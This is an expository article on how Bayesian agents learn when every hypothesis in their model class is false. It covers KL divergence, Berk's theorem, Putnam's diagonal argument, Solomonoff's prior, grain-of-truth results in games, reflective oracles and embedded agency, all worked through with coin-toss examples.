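# Learning and belief revision when every available hypothesis is false

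## Learning when every hypothesis is false

Bayesian learning is the standard formal account of how an agent should revise its beliefs. The agent first gives each hypothesis a weight, its prior probability. As data arrive, weight moves toward the hypotheses under which those data were more probable. Most of the method's well-known guarantees assume that one of the hypotheses is true. Often none is, because the process behind the data is more complicated than anything the agent can write down. Statisticians, economists and theorists of artificial agents have all asked what happens to learning in that case. Tossing a coin is enough to illustrate the difficulty.

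A coin is fair, but an agent considers only two possibilities: that it lands heads with probability 0.25 on every toss, or with probability 0.75. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) uses this example to show how beliefs can fail to settle.

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow as arithmetic on odds. The posterior odds between two hypotheses are the ratio of their weights after the agent has taken the data into account, and the rule reads:

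posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the data under one hypothesis ÷ probability of the data under the other)

With equal priors, the odds in favor of the 0.75 hypothesis start at 1 to 1. A head has probability 0.75 under that hypothesis and 0.25 under the other, so each head multiplies the odds by 3 and each tail divides them by 3. The run heads, heads, tails, heads, heads takes the odds through 3, 9, 3, 9 and 27 to 1, which puts 96% of the probability on the 0.75 hypothesis. After h heads and t tails the odds are 3 to the power (h − t), so they depend only on the surplus of heads over tails. Ten heads in ten tosses and 505 heads in a thousand produce the same odds, 59,049 to 1.

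| Heads in 100 tosses | Odds for 0.75 against 0.25 | Weight on 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | 1 to 81 | 1.2% |
| 50 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 52 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| 55 | 59,049 to 1 | 99.998% |

All four of these counts are ordinary results for a fair coin. An exact 50–50 split occurs only about 8% of the time, and any other count leaves the agent with at least 90% of its weight on one of two false hypotheses. The agent's arithmetic is correct, and those odds would be right if the coin were one of the two it considers.

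### Terms, and a measure of falsehood

A hypothesis here is one complete assignment of probabilities to the data the agent may see. "Heads with probability 0.75, each toss independent of the others" is a hypothesis; many authors call this a "model" or "parameter value". The model class is the fixed set of hypotheses that the agent can represent and give weight to, which for the coin has two members. The true process is the set of probabilities that generate the data. A learning problem is realizable if the true process is in the model class and has positive prior weight. Game theorists call this condition a "grain of truth" in the prior. A model class is misspecified if it contains neither the true process nor hypotheses arbitrarily close to it.

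"Close" needs a measure, and the usual one starts from forecasting. Suppose a forecaster states a probability before each toss and then pays a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The sum of these penalties is the log loss. A forecaster who uses the 0.75 hypothesis pays 0.288 for each head and 1.386 for each tail (in natural logarithms). On a fair coin that averages 0.837 per toss. A forecaster who knows that the coin is fair pays 0.693 every time. The difference, 0.144, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the 0.75 hypothesis from the true process: the extra log loss per observation expected from forecasting with that hypothesis instead of the truth. For a coin with true heads probability p and a hypothesis q, the formula is

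KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

By symmetry the 0.25 hypothesis also scores 0.144, so the agent's two hypotheses are equally false.

KL divergence is zero only when the hypothesis and the true process agree on the probabilities, but it is not an ordinary distance, because swapping the two can change its value. It is 0.144 when the true coin is fair and the hypothesis is 0.75, but 0.131 when the true coin is 0.75 and the hypothesis is "fair". *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) still gives a reason to use the logarithm, which is that every scoring rule with two attractive properties, being proper and being local, is equivalent to the logarithmic one. A rule is proper if a forecaster can expect no better score than the one it gets by stating the true probabilities, and local if the score depends only on the probability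 given to what actually happened.

An extra loss of 0.144 per toss adds up. On 100 tosses that split evenly, the fair hypothesis would have assigned the observed sequence about 1.8 million times the probability that either of the agent's hypotheses assigned it. The agent never makes that comparison, because posterior odds compare only hypotheses in its class, which doesn't include the fair coin.

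### Three conditions that resemble misspecification

An agent can be badly wrong for a while even when its problem is realizable. If the fair coin is added to the class with a prior of one in a million, and the rest is split equally between 0.25 and 0.75, the agent behaves much like the original one for the first few dozen tosses. But the log odds of the fair coin against each false hypothesis rise by an average of 0.144 per toss, and if heads and tails stay level, the fair coin outweighs both rivals together after about 96 tosses. A lopsided run would make this take longer. A tiny prior therefore delays learning, but a prior of exactly zero prevents it, because updating multiplies the prior and so leaves it at zero.

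Leaving out the true process need not do harm either, provided that the class comes close enough to it. Suppose the true coin is fair, and the class contains only coins with heads probabilities 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on without end, each with some positive weight. The KL divergence is 0.0002 for the 0.49 coin and 0.000002 for the 0.499 coin, and it keeps shrinking toward zero, so the agent can get arbitrarily close to the truth. A more familiar case is a prior that spreads its weight evenly over all heads probabilities from 0 to 1. The value 0.5 then has zero weight, but the agent can still learn because every interval around 0.5 has positive weight.

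Learning depends on the prior weight near the truth, with nearness measured by KL divergence. As Esponda and Pouzo's 2026 chapter recounts, Schwartz proved in 1965 that beliefs concentrate around the true process if the prior gives positive weight to every KL neighbourhood of it and if statistical tests can separate it from the alternatives. Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1986 that the condition on the prior can fail in classes that a finite list of parameters cannot describe. A prior can come close to the truth in a weaker sense, put no weight on small KL neighbourhoods of it, and leave the agent unable to learn it.

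A true hypothesis in the class can also be of little use. For example, if a computer program generates the "tosses", the agent may have the code but lack the computing power to run it. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the next head under this hypothesis. The agent cannot calculate that probability, so it does not know whether to raise or lower the hypothesis's odds. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call this logical uncertainty in *Embedded Agency*, an informal survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about. Their example is an agent that knows the true physics and the initial conditions of its world but can infer the consequences only very approximately. Such an agent needs more computation, or a good way of guessing the results of computations it has not finished, and extra hypotheses would not help it.

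Logical uncertainty and misspecification partly overlap, though. Demski and Garrabrant note that no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. So an agent that puts a computable prior on mathematical claims and updates on each new proof has no correct hypothesis in its class, and its beliefs swing wildly as it sees more proofs.

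### Closed, complete and open problems

Misspecification is a relation between a model class and a process, and it can hold whether or not anyone knows about it. Statisticians use a classification from Bernardo and Smith (1994) that also takes into account what the researcher knows. In the version that Yao and colleagues adopt, a problem is M-closed, where M stands for the model class, if the true process is in the class but the researcher does not know which member it is. It is M-complete if the true process is outside the class and the researcher has a belief about what it is, but prefers to use the class because its members are easier to compute with or to explain. It is M-open if the researcher knows that the true process is outside the class and cannot write it down for lack of time, expertise or computing power.

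The coin example can illustrate all three cases. If the coin comes from a workshop that makes only 0.25 coins and 0.75 coins, the problem is M-closed. If someone believes the coin is fair but must report through a device with two settings, the problem is M-complete, and she can solve it by choosing the setting with the higher expected payoff, given a fair coin. If someone has watched a thousand tosses, is sure that neither setting is right, and suspects a dependence between tosses that she cannot describe, the problem is M-open.

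*Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) remarks that the definitions of M-complete and M-open "are not entirely agreed upon". For Bernardo and Smith, an M-open problem still has a true model, but nobody can specify it. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, reserve the term for problems in which nobody can even conceive of a true model, so that it would be wrong to assume one exists. KL divergence is measured from a true process, so on Le and Clarke's definition an M-open problem has no KL divergences and hence no hypothesis that is closest to the truth. The 2024 paper therefore adopts the M-complete assumption when it derives its long-run results. Theorems about false hypotheses generally posit a true process to which the agent has no access.

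The agent with the coin has neither an M-closed problem as Yao and colleagues define one, since the truth is outside its class, nor an M-open one, since it doesn't know this. (The 2024 paper calls a problem closed when one of the candidates is *believed* to cover the true process, so by that definition the agent has an M-closed problem and is mistaken.) Working statisticians are seldom unaware that the truth is outside their class of models. *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"* (2018) says, "In real life, we are just about always in the M-open scenario". It also says that scientists who assume a problem is closed can ignore their uncertainty about whether they understand the process and attend only to the randomness within it.

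### A short history

The statistical study of the problem goes back to Berk (1966), who examined where beliefs go as the sample grows, without assuming that the model is correct, in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. He showed that, under certain conditions, beliefs end up within a particular set of hypotheses, now understood as those with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. He also gave an example, of which the coin is a version, where beliefs never settle on any one hypothesis in that set. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to classes of hypotheses that no finite list of parameters can describe.

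Economists approached the problem differently, and for some time without drawing on Berk's theorem. Hahn wrote in 1973 that an economy is in equilibrium only once new data no longer lead anyone to revise a theory. Arrow and Green, in unpublished work of the same year, asked when such a state exists and whether learning could reach it, and Kirman in 1975 studied firms with erroneous theories of their market. Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, analysed a monopolist with a wrong picture of demand, for whom no single price is a steady state. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, made the connection to Berk's theorem systematic and gave a general account of where such agents can settle. The economists added actions that affect what an agent observes. The price that a monopolist charges determines which sales figures it sees, whereas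 nobody's opinion of a coin affects the tosses. Esponda and Pouzo acknowledge in 2026 that most of these models still assume that agents never suspect that their own model class is wrong. Work on agents who do is recent.

Demski and Garrabrant argued that an artificial agent that is part of its environment has a false model class because it is smaller than the environment and cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of it. They also noted that without realizability, beliefs may oscillate forever, stated probabilities may not match frequencies, and estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causal structure may be bad.

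### What the coin leaves open

Before the first toss, the agent puts half of its weight on 0.75 and half on 0.25, so it gives heads a probability of exactly 0.5. This forecast is correct, but only because the two hypotheses happen to average to the true probability. After 52 heads in 100 tosses, the forecast has risen to 0.74, so the data have made it less accurate. The agent would now pay up to 74 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar on heads and is worth 50 cents. Whether more tosses would correct the forecast depends on where the agent's beliefs go in the long run and whether they stay there.

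It is harder to say what the agent should do, especially once it suspects that both hypotheses are false. It is then unclear what a probability for either of them would mean. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports this "logical tension" as the main objection to averaging over models in M-open problems. Like most of the literature, it then assumes a user who is comfortable assigning the probabilities anyway. A less comfortable agent would have to decide whether to keep updating as if one of the two hypotheses were true, or to use the tosses in some other way, perhaps to look for a third hypothesis.

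## Why an agent's hypotheses leave out the world

The designer of the agent with two coins could easily fix the problem by adding a fair coin to the agent's hypotheses. According to several well-known arguments, there is no such fix in general, because the hypotheses of an agent with limited memory or computing power will leave out the process that generates its data, however carefully someone chooses them. The arguments start from different premises, and some prove much less than others.

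### The size argument

*Embedded Agency* begins with the agent's size. An agent that is part of the world stores its hypotheses in its own memory, which is also part of the world. A complete description of the world must therefore cover the agent, including the memory that holds the description. *Embedded World-Models*, Demski and Garrabrant's essay on this part of their survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that the agent's model of itself would have to be as big as the whole agent, which would leave no room for a model of anything else.

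Ten bits of memory have 1,024 possible states. A world made up of those ten bits and ten more has 1,048,576, so the memory cannot have a separate state for each state of the world.

The premise that a description must be as large as the thing it describes is weak. A short program can print a billion digits of pi, and a very large world could in principle follow short laws from a simple starting point. Self-reference need not be an obstacle either, because a program can have access to its own complete code. An agent's hypotheses might therefore include the true laws of its world, and the agent would lack only the consequences of those laws. Demski and Garrabrant accept this, but they treat it as a case of logical uncertainty, in which a true hypothesis is of little use to the agent.

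Bayesian learning also needs less than the size argument assumes, because a hypothesis only has to cover the data that the agent may see. A coin toss involves a thumb, air currents and more than 10²² atoms, yet "heads with probability 0.5, each toss independent of the others" takes one line to write and may be exactly right about the tosses. So the argument rules out a full record of the world, but it does not show that every hypothesis about a narrow stream of data is false. The argument is stronger when the data are rich. A robot whose camera shows a street, the people on it and the robot's own arms would need a hypothesis about nearly everything that affects the picture.

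### A sequence built against the forecaster

Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument applies to a bare stream of heads and tails. He directed it at Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a programme that sought a formula for the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2018) explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam took the programme's aim to be a universal learning machine. Such a machine would have to be computable, and it would have to recognise any computable pattern, meaning that if a computable hypothesis is true, its degree of confirmation must eventually rise above 0.5 and stay there. Putnam proved that no machine can meet both requirements.

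For any forecaster that a computer can run, the proof constructs a sequence of coin tosses by calculating the forecaster's probability of heads before each toss. If that probability is above one half, the next outcome is tails. Otherwise, it is heads. The forecaster therefore never assigns a probability above one half to the actual outcome.

The agent with the 0.25 and 0.75 coins starts with a forecast of 0.5, so the first outcome is heads. That raises the odds for the 0.75 coin to 3 to 1 and the forecast to 0.625, so the second outcome is tails. The odds then return to 1 to 1, and the cycle repeats. The sequence simply alternates between heads and tails, but the agent never learns this because neither of its hypotheses allows one toss to depend on another.

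Suppose its designer now adds "alternate, starting with heads" as a third hypothesis and gives each of the three a prior of one third. The same recipe produces a different sequence:

| Toss | Two hypotheses: forecast of heads | Outcome | Three hypotheses: forecast of heads | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | heads | 0.667 | tails |
| 2 | 0.625 | tails | 0.375 | heads |
| 3 | 0.5 | heads | 0.5 | heads |
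| 4 | 0.625 | tails | 0.625 | tails |
| 5 | 0.5 | heads | 0.5 | heads |

The new hypothesis makes the agent expect heads on the first toss, so the recipe gives tails, which refutes the new hypothesis. The designer could add the new sequence too, but the recipe would then produce another new sequence.

No computable prior escapes. Since each outcome had a probability of at most one half, the forecaster's log loss grows by at least log 2, or 0.693, per step, and its joint probability for the first n outcomes is at most 2⁻ⁿ. The rule that generates the sequence gives those outcomes probability 1. If the rule had prior weight w, it would by itself keep the agent's probability for the outcomes at w or above, however long the sequence ran. For a weight of one in a million, that becomes impossible at the twentieth toss, and for any other positive weight it becomes impossible eventually. The rule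 must therefore have had a weight of zero. Yet the rule is computable, because anyone who can run the forecaster can also compare its forecasts with one half. (If a computer can only approximate the forecasts, the comparison needs a small margin of error, and the guaranteed loss per step is slightly less than log 2.)

So every computable agent leaves out some computable process, but the agent's own data may not come from such a process. Coins, for example, don't respond to forecasts, and an agent loses nothing by excluding a process it never meets. The argument matters in practice only if something in the environment can predict the agent and has a reason to thwart it. MIRI's example is a mapmaker who has to draw the final route of an unfinished road, while the builders look at the map and deliberately build a different route.

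### A prior over every computable process

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that seems to include everything Putnam's machine would need. The prior probability of a sequence is the chance that a universal computer, which can run any program, produces output beginning with that sequence when it is fed random bits. The chance of getting a particular n-bit program is about 2⁻ⁿ, so every computable process has positive weight, and shorter programs have more weight.

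The resulting forecasts are not computable, as Putnam's argument implies. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and add up the chances of those that have printed a given sequence so far. This total rises toward the sequence's probability from below, but nobody can tell how close it is. Forecasting the next outcome is harder still, because it requires dividing one such probability by another, and the ratio of two lower bounds may be too high or too low.

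Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's proposal, which Leonid Levin developed in 1970, escapes Putnam's argument in one respect but not in another. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) presents the approach as an attempt to meet two plausible computability requirements for a universal predictor, and generalises Putnam's construction to show that the attempt fails. An agent can have either a computable prior that leaves out some computable processes, or a prior that includes them all but that no computer can use exactly.

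Demski and Garrabrant object that the idealisation in Solomonoff's prior removes what they want to explain. They have some sympathy with the defence that nobody meant the prior to run on a computer. They compare the dispute to one in which a programmer complains that an abstract model is intractable and a theorist answers that its purpose is to explain things that are tractable. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, plans with Solomonoff's prior, and it can consider every computable environment only because it is itself uncomputable. A world with a second AIXI in it would therefore not be among the worlds that the first considers.

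Using the prior does not commit anyone to believing that the world is computable. MIRI suggests treating the prior's hypotheses as rival forecasters. The agent's log loss can exceed that of any one forecaster by only a limited amount, even if none of them is true. This limit applies to forecasts, but the optimality results that the essay cites for AIXI's actions all assume realizability.

### Learners who model one another

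Games can provide the opponent that Putnam's construction requires. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The player who wants them to differ should show whichever side the opponent considers less likely, as in Putnam's construction. Demski and Garrabrant point out that assuming realizability may therefore be inconsistent when players all learn about one another, whereas for a single learner the assumption may be unrealistic but is usually consistent.

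Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied such players in 1993. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes their result. The players repeat a known game forever. Each has a prior over the others' strategies and maximises its own expected reward, with later rewards counting for less. Kalai and Lehrer assumed that each player's beliefs give positive probability to anything that has a positive probability of happening, which holds if every prior gives positive weight to the others' true strategies. Under this assumption, the players' forecasts become accurate, and their play approaches that of an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone.

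This grain of truth is hard to provide because the true strategies are best responses to such priors. A class of strategies therefore has to contain the best responses to beliefs about that class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a small class that meets this condition for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in it cooperates until some fixed time, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. A player who believes that the opponent uses one of these strategies does best to use one too. The condition fails if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, because a player who may be facing tit-for-tat can have reason to cooperate again after a round of mutual defection, and no strategy in the enlarged class does that.

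John Nachbar showed in papers of 1997 and 2005 that the problem is not peculiar to small examples. His result covers repeated games in which no player has an action that is always at least as good as the alternatives, and in which moving second, with the opponent's action in view, is worth more than moving first. In Wyeth and colleagues' summary, no class of strategies for such a game can satisfy four conditions together:

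- Each player learns to predict the others.
- The class still contains a strategy after simple changes to it, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- For every strategy that randomises, the class has a deterministic one whose every action has more than some fixed probability under the randomising strategy.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

Matching pennies with deterministic strategies shows the conflict between predicting an opponent and responding well. If the opponent uses the same strategy as the player who wants a match, but with heads and tails swapped, the coins differ every round and that player always loses. Yet the player's hypothesis class contains the swapped strategy, so the player should learn to predict the opponent's coin and could then win by copying it. The player must therefore be failing either to predict the opponent or to respond well.

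In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a difficulty with randomising as a solution to this problem. A player who maximises expected reward randomises only when two actions have exactly the same expected value. If the payoffs are changed by small random amounts drawn from a continuous distribution, an exact tie has probability zero. The players then don't randomise, so each either fails to predict the other or passes up a sure win.

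### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced a device that avoids these results. In computability theory, an oracle is a hypothetical black box that answers questions programs cannot settle themselves. A reflective oracle takes a program, an input and a number p, and indicates whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program may consult the same oracle while it runs, so the oracle has to give correct answers about programs that depend on its answers.

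A liar-like program tests whether this is possible. The program consults the oracle on whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered "1", the program would always output 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering "0" fails in the same way. But the definition allows the oracle to randomise when the true probability equals p exactly, and here p is 1/2. If the oracle answers "1" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, like a fair coin, so both answers are permissible.

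Leike and colleagues use a model class containing every environment that a randomising program with access to such an oracle can generate. This includes all computable environments. A Bayesian agent with a prior over the class can use the oracle to calculate its best actions, so environments that include such agents also belong to the class. Each agent's prior therefore has a grain of truth even when the other agents are as capable as it is.

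The construction avoids Nachbar's result by violating his condition on deterministic strategies. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy in the class that goes through a list of all programs and, at each step, does the opposite of what the oracle predicts for the next program. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so none can match this one at every step. Foster and Young's argument does not apply either, because it needs payoffs that vary by arbitrary real numbers, and because the oracle can shift the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

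No computer can run a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues proved that a program can produce approximations that converge to one, but no one can tell how close they are at any given time, and they describe their solution as "purely theoretical". All the players must use the same oracle, which determines in advance how their beliefs about one another fit together. MIRI adds that the agents need unlimited processing power and so know every consequence of their beliefs. The construction therefore addresses the problem of mutual prediction but not the problem of size.

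A grain of truth is also not always enough. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players are playing matching pennies without knowing it. The player who wants a match repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Either could do better by changing strategy, but neither tries, because each has a prior that gives very high probability to earning nothing ever again after any change. If the players instead use Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current weights and acts on it for a while, they converge to an approximate equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues note that the 2016 paper concentrated on games unknown to the players and did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply one for known repeated games.

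In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) apply the same device to agents whose hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself, so the agent has to predict its own actions along with everything else. They too call it challenging to secure a grain of truth for any non-trivial class of hypotheses.

### Small worlds

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave Bayesian decision theory its standard axioms, but Savage did not expect anyone to apply them to everything at once. He distinguished the grand world, in which a state specifies everything that could concern the agent, from the small worlds in which people frame their decisions. A small world ignores some distinctions among grand-world states. For example, the small-world state "the coin lands heads" covers many grand-world states that differ in the coin's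 position and the weather outside.

This supports the second reply to the size argument. Ignoring a distinction is different from excluding a possibility. Every grand-world state falls under either heads or tails, so a small world of coin tosses excludes no possibility, and a hypothesis about it can be true. The agent with two coins went wrong within its small world by leaving out the fair coin.

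An agent must choose its small world before it can calculate anything within it. Suppose that the tosses depend on which of two people throws the coin, but the agent's small world leaves out the thrower. The agent can then represent the tosses correctly only with hypotheses in which they depend on one another in some complicated way, and it may have no such hypotheses. Savage had no general rule for choosing a small world well and thought the choice was a matter of judgement and experience.

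### The big world hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, Javed and Sutton (2024) proposed a related idea, the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is bigger than the agent, so the agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution and should keep adapting an approximate one. Earlier work usually modelled this by capping the agent's memory, computation or energy. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object that such caps can be arbitrary and limit the gains from building a larger agent. They instead derive the limit on the agent's capacity from its place inside its environment.

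Lewandowski and colleagues require an environment that can simulate any algorithm and in which the same local rule governs every part. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Predicting a cell's colour one step ahead requires knowing the colours of a block of 9 cells, and predicting it two steps ahead requires 25. An agent is a finite patch of the environment that receives inputs, updates an internal state and produces outputs. They prove that, given a suitable boundary around the patch, the rest of the environment is a partially observable decision process for the agent, which is the standard model of acting on incomplete information.

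They also prove that some input–output sequences are impossible for any such agent, because it has finitely many internal states and the environment can carry out computations that need unbounded memory. This is true of agents of every size, since a larger agent is still a finite patch. The proof makes the size argument exact, but only as a claim about capacity, because the agents have no prior and no model class. A finite agent could still hold a true and simple hypothesis about the inputs it happens to receive.

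The claim that an agent should never stop learning depends on a measure called *interactivity*. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it. An agent's interactivity is the complexity of its future behaviour minus the complexity of that same behaviour when the program is given the agent's past behaviour as input. An agent that repeats one action forever scores close to zero because its future behaviour is simple. So does an agent that acts on coin tosses, because its past behaviour doesn't help predict what it will do next.

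An agent's capacity sets an upper limit on its interactivity, since a finite machine cannot produce behaviour much more complex than itself. Larger agents can reach higher interactivity, and the proof describes one that uses part of its memory to record the past and the rest to search by brute force for behaviour that is complex but predictable. Because nobody can compute the shortest program in general, Lewandowski and colleagues substitute a measure based on the agent's own prediction errors. They prove that an agent that maximises this measure does worse if it stops learning.

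That conclusion depends heavily on the measure, which compares the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of a frozen copy. If learning stops, the two predictors are identical and the score is zero. Lewandowski and colleagues describe their thesis that interactivity captures the ability to keep adapting as speculative and philosophical. Their experiment had no outside world, and the agent observed only its own actions. Agents with deep linear networks sustained their interactivity, at higher levels when the networks were larger. Agents with nonlinear networks did not sustain it, perhaps partly because their training was unstable. The objective itself required the agents to keep learning, and would have done so however small the world was.

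## The best-fitting false hypothesis and what it guarantees

When all of an agent's hypotheses are false, some may still be less wrong than others. Suppose an agent watches a fair coin but considers only heads probabilities of 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, each with a prior weight of one quarter. In the long run, nearly all the weight moves to 0.6 and stays there. Esponda and Pouzo use this case to illustrate Berk's theorem, which explains why this happens.

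| Heads probability | KL divergence from the fair coin | Odds for 0.6 against it after 100 heads in 200 tosses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.144 | 53 billion to 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.087 | 630,000 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | – |
| 0.9 | 0.511 | 4 × 10⁴² to 1 |

The closest rival is 0.3. Each head doubles the odds for 0.6 against it (0.6 ÷ 0.3), and each tail multiplies them by 4/7 (0.4 ÷ 0.7). A head and a tail together multiply the odds by 8/7, so a hundred such pairs bring them to about 630,000 to 1. The KL divergences give the same figure. The drift between the two hypotheses, which is the average rise in the log odds per toss, is 0.087 − 0.020 = 0.067, and 200 tosses add 13.35.

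After 200 tosses, chance can still leave 0.3 ahead of 0.6. This requires 89 or fewer heads, which happens about 7% of the time. After 1,000 tosses, 0.3 is ahead in fewer than one run in 2,000.

### Berk's theorem

In Esponda and Pouzo's version of the theorem, the observations are independent and all come from the same true process. For any closed set of hypotheses that contains no best-fitting one, let ρ be the gap between the smallest KL divergence in that set and the smallest in the whole class. With probability one, the agent's weight on the set shrinks toward zero exponentially, at a rate of about ρ per observation. If a single hypothesis fits best, all the weight ends up on it or arbitrarily close to it. If several tie, as 0.25 and 0.75 do for a fair coin, the theorem shows only that all the weight ends up on or arbitrarily close to the tied hypotheses, not how it is divided among them.

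The theorem needs some regularity conditions:

- The parameters that label the hypotheses form a closed and bounded set.
- The probabilities change continuously with the parameters, and they stay within a manageable factor of the true ones. (A two-headed coin would break this condition, because it gives tails a probability of zero.)
- The prior density stays above some positive minimum, so no region of the class starts with zero weight.

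The proof compares each hypothesis with the true process, although the agent cannot. For each observation, the proof subtracts the logarithm of the true probability from the logarithm of the probability that the hypothesis gave. By the law of large numbers, the average of these differences approaches its expected value, which is minus the KL divergence of the hypothesis. So after n observations, a hypothesis with divergence K has given the data roughly e^(−nK) times their true probability. When the agent compares two hypotheses, the true probability cancels out, leaving the difference between their divergences.

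That is enough for four coins. If the class contains every coin from 0.6 to 0.9, there are infinitely many averages to follow, and at any moment some hypothesis might fit unusually well by chance. Continuity and the bounded parameter set prevent this. Neighbouring hypotheses give nearly the same probabilities, so a finite number of them can represent all the others, and the averages approach their limits together.

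The posterior weight on the badly fitting set is that set's contribution to the probability of the data divided by the contribution of the whole class. Relative to the true probability of the data, the numerator is at most about e^(−n(K + ρ)), where K is now the smallest divergence in the class. The hypotheses with a divergence below K + ρ/2 have some positive prior weight w, so they alone contribute at least about w × e^(−n(K + ρ/2)) to the denominator. The fraction is therefore at most about e^(−nρ/2) ÷ w, which goes to zero as n grows. Counting only hypotheses with a divergence even closer to K brings the exponential rate as near to ρ as one likes.

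An older theorem, due to Joseph Doob, implies that a Bayesian agent is certain in advance that its beliefs will converge, but this certainty assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses generates the data. An agent that considers only the 0.25 and 0.75 coins is equally certain, yet its beliefs do not converge if the coin is fair. Berk's theorem instead uses the probabilities of the true process.

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the hypothesis that gave the data the highest probability. Halbert White showed in 1982 that, like Bayesian learning, it ends up at the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence. Neither result limits how much data this can take, and in some regression problems a Bayesian's weight concentrates very slowly.

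### Dependent data and larger classes

Successive observations are often dependent, as with daily temperatures and share prices. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, replaces the law of large numbers with a weaker requirement, the asymptotic equipartition property of information theory. Each hypothesis's extra log loss per observation, compared with the true process, must converge to a limit. This limit, called the hypothesis's divergence rate, replaces the KL divergence. Under further assumptions, the agent's weight concentrates where the divergence rate is lowest.

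The further assumptions are needed because, for any string of tosses, there is a hypothesis on which that string repeats forever. After 20 tosses of a fair coin, the hypothesis that repeats those 20 assigns them a probability of 1, while the fair-coin hypothesis assigns them about one in a million. That repeating hypothesis will almost certainly fail within a few more tosses, but by then another one fits the longer record. If the prior gives such hypotheses too much weight, belief can keep shifting from one to the next and never settle on the best-fitting hypothesis.

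How much prior weight on the memorisers is too much depends on how badly the rest of the class fits. A true hypothesis can compete with the memorisers because the prior divides their weight among a vast number of possible strings. A hypothesis that diverges from the truth by 0.02 per toss falls behind them exponentially. Shalizi therefore requires the prior weight on badly behaved hypotheses to shrink exponentially as the sample grows, at more than twice the lowest divergence rate in the class. Nobody can check this from the prior alone, since the divergence rate depends on the unknown true process. Shalizi doubts that conditions on the prior alone could guarantee convergence, at least with these methods, and calls one of the assumptions "frankly annoying" because it is awkward to verify.

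Shalizi's main example shows how forecasts can converge while beliefs do not. At each step, a mechanism produces either one tail or a pair of heads, with equal probability, so runs of heads always have even length. The agent's class contains every hypothesis on which the next toss depends only on the last k tosses, for any finite k, and neither outcome ever has probability zero. None of these hypotheses is true, because predicting the next toss during a run of heads requires knowing whether the number of heads so far is odd or even, and a run can be longer than any fixed k.

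However, hypotheses with longer memories come closer to the truth, and their divergence rates approach zero. The class is like the endless list of coins with heads probabilities 0.49, 0.499 and so on, which also omits the truth but comes arbitrarily near it. The agent keeps shifting weight to hypotheses with longer memories, so the weight on any one hypothesis tends to zero. The agent's forecasts still converge to the true probabilities. But the agent will always consider it possible to see a single head between two tails, which never happens. Some non-Bayesian methods correctly rule this out.

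Shalizi gives an upper limit on the forecasting error that can remain when the lowest divergence rate is above zero. For coins, this implies that the agent's probability of heads ends up differing from the true probability by at most the square root of the smallest KL divergence in its class. For the agent with four coins, the limit is 0.14 and the actual error is 0.1.

The infinite-dimensional classes that Kleijn and van der Vaart cover pose another difficulty besides a prior with no weight near the best-fitting hypothesis. Esponda and Pouzo point out that the best-fitting hypotheses may not be well separated from the rest. In a closed and bounded set of coins, any coin that is clearly different from the best one also fits clearly worse, but in an infinite-dimensional class, a sequence of hypotheses can stay far from the best one while the gap in KL divergence shrinks toward zero. The rate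 ρ in the proof is then zero, which makes the exponential bound useless. Kleijn and van der Vaart therefore need statistical tests that can distinguish the best-fitting hypothesis from its rivals, and such tests can be hard to construct.

### A guarantee that needs no truth

Berk's theorem assumes that the data come from a stable source. Every Bayesian agent also has the limit on extra log loss that Solomonoff's prior provides, and this limit holds for every possible sequence of data.

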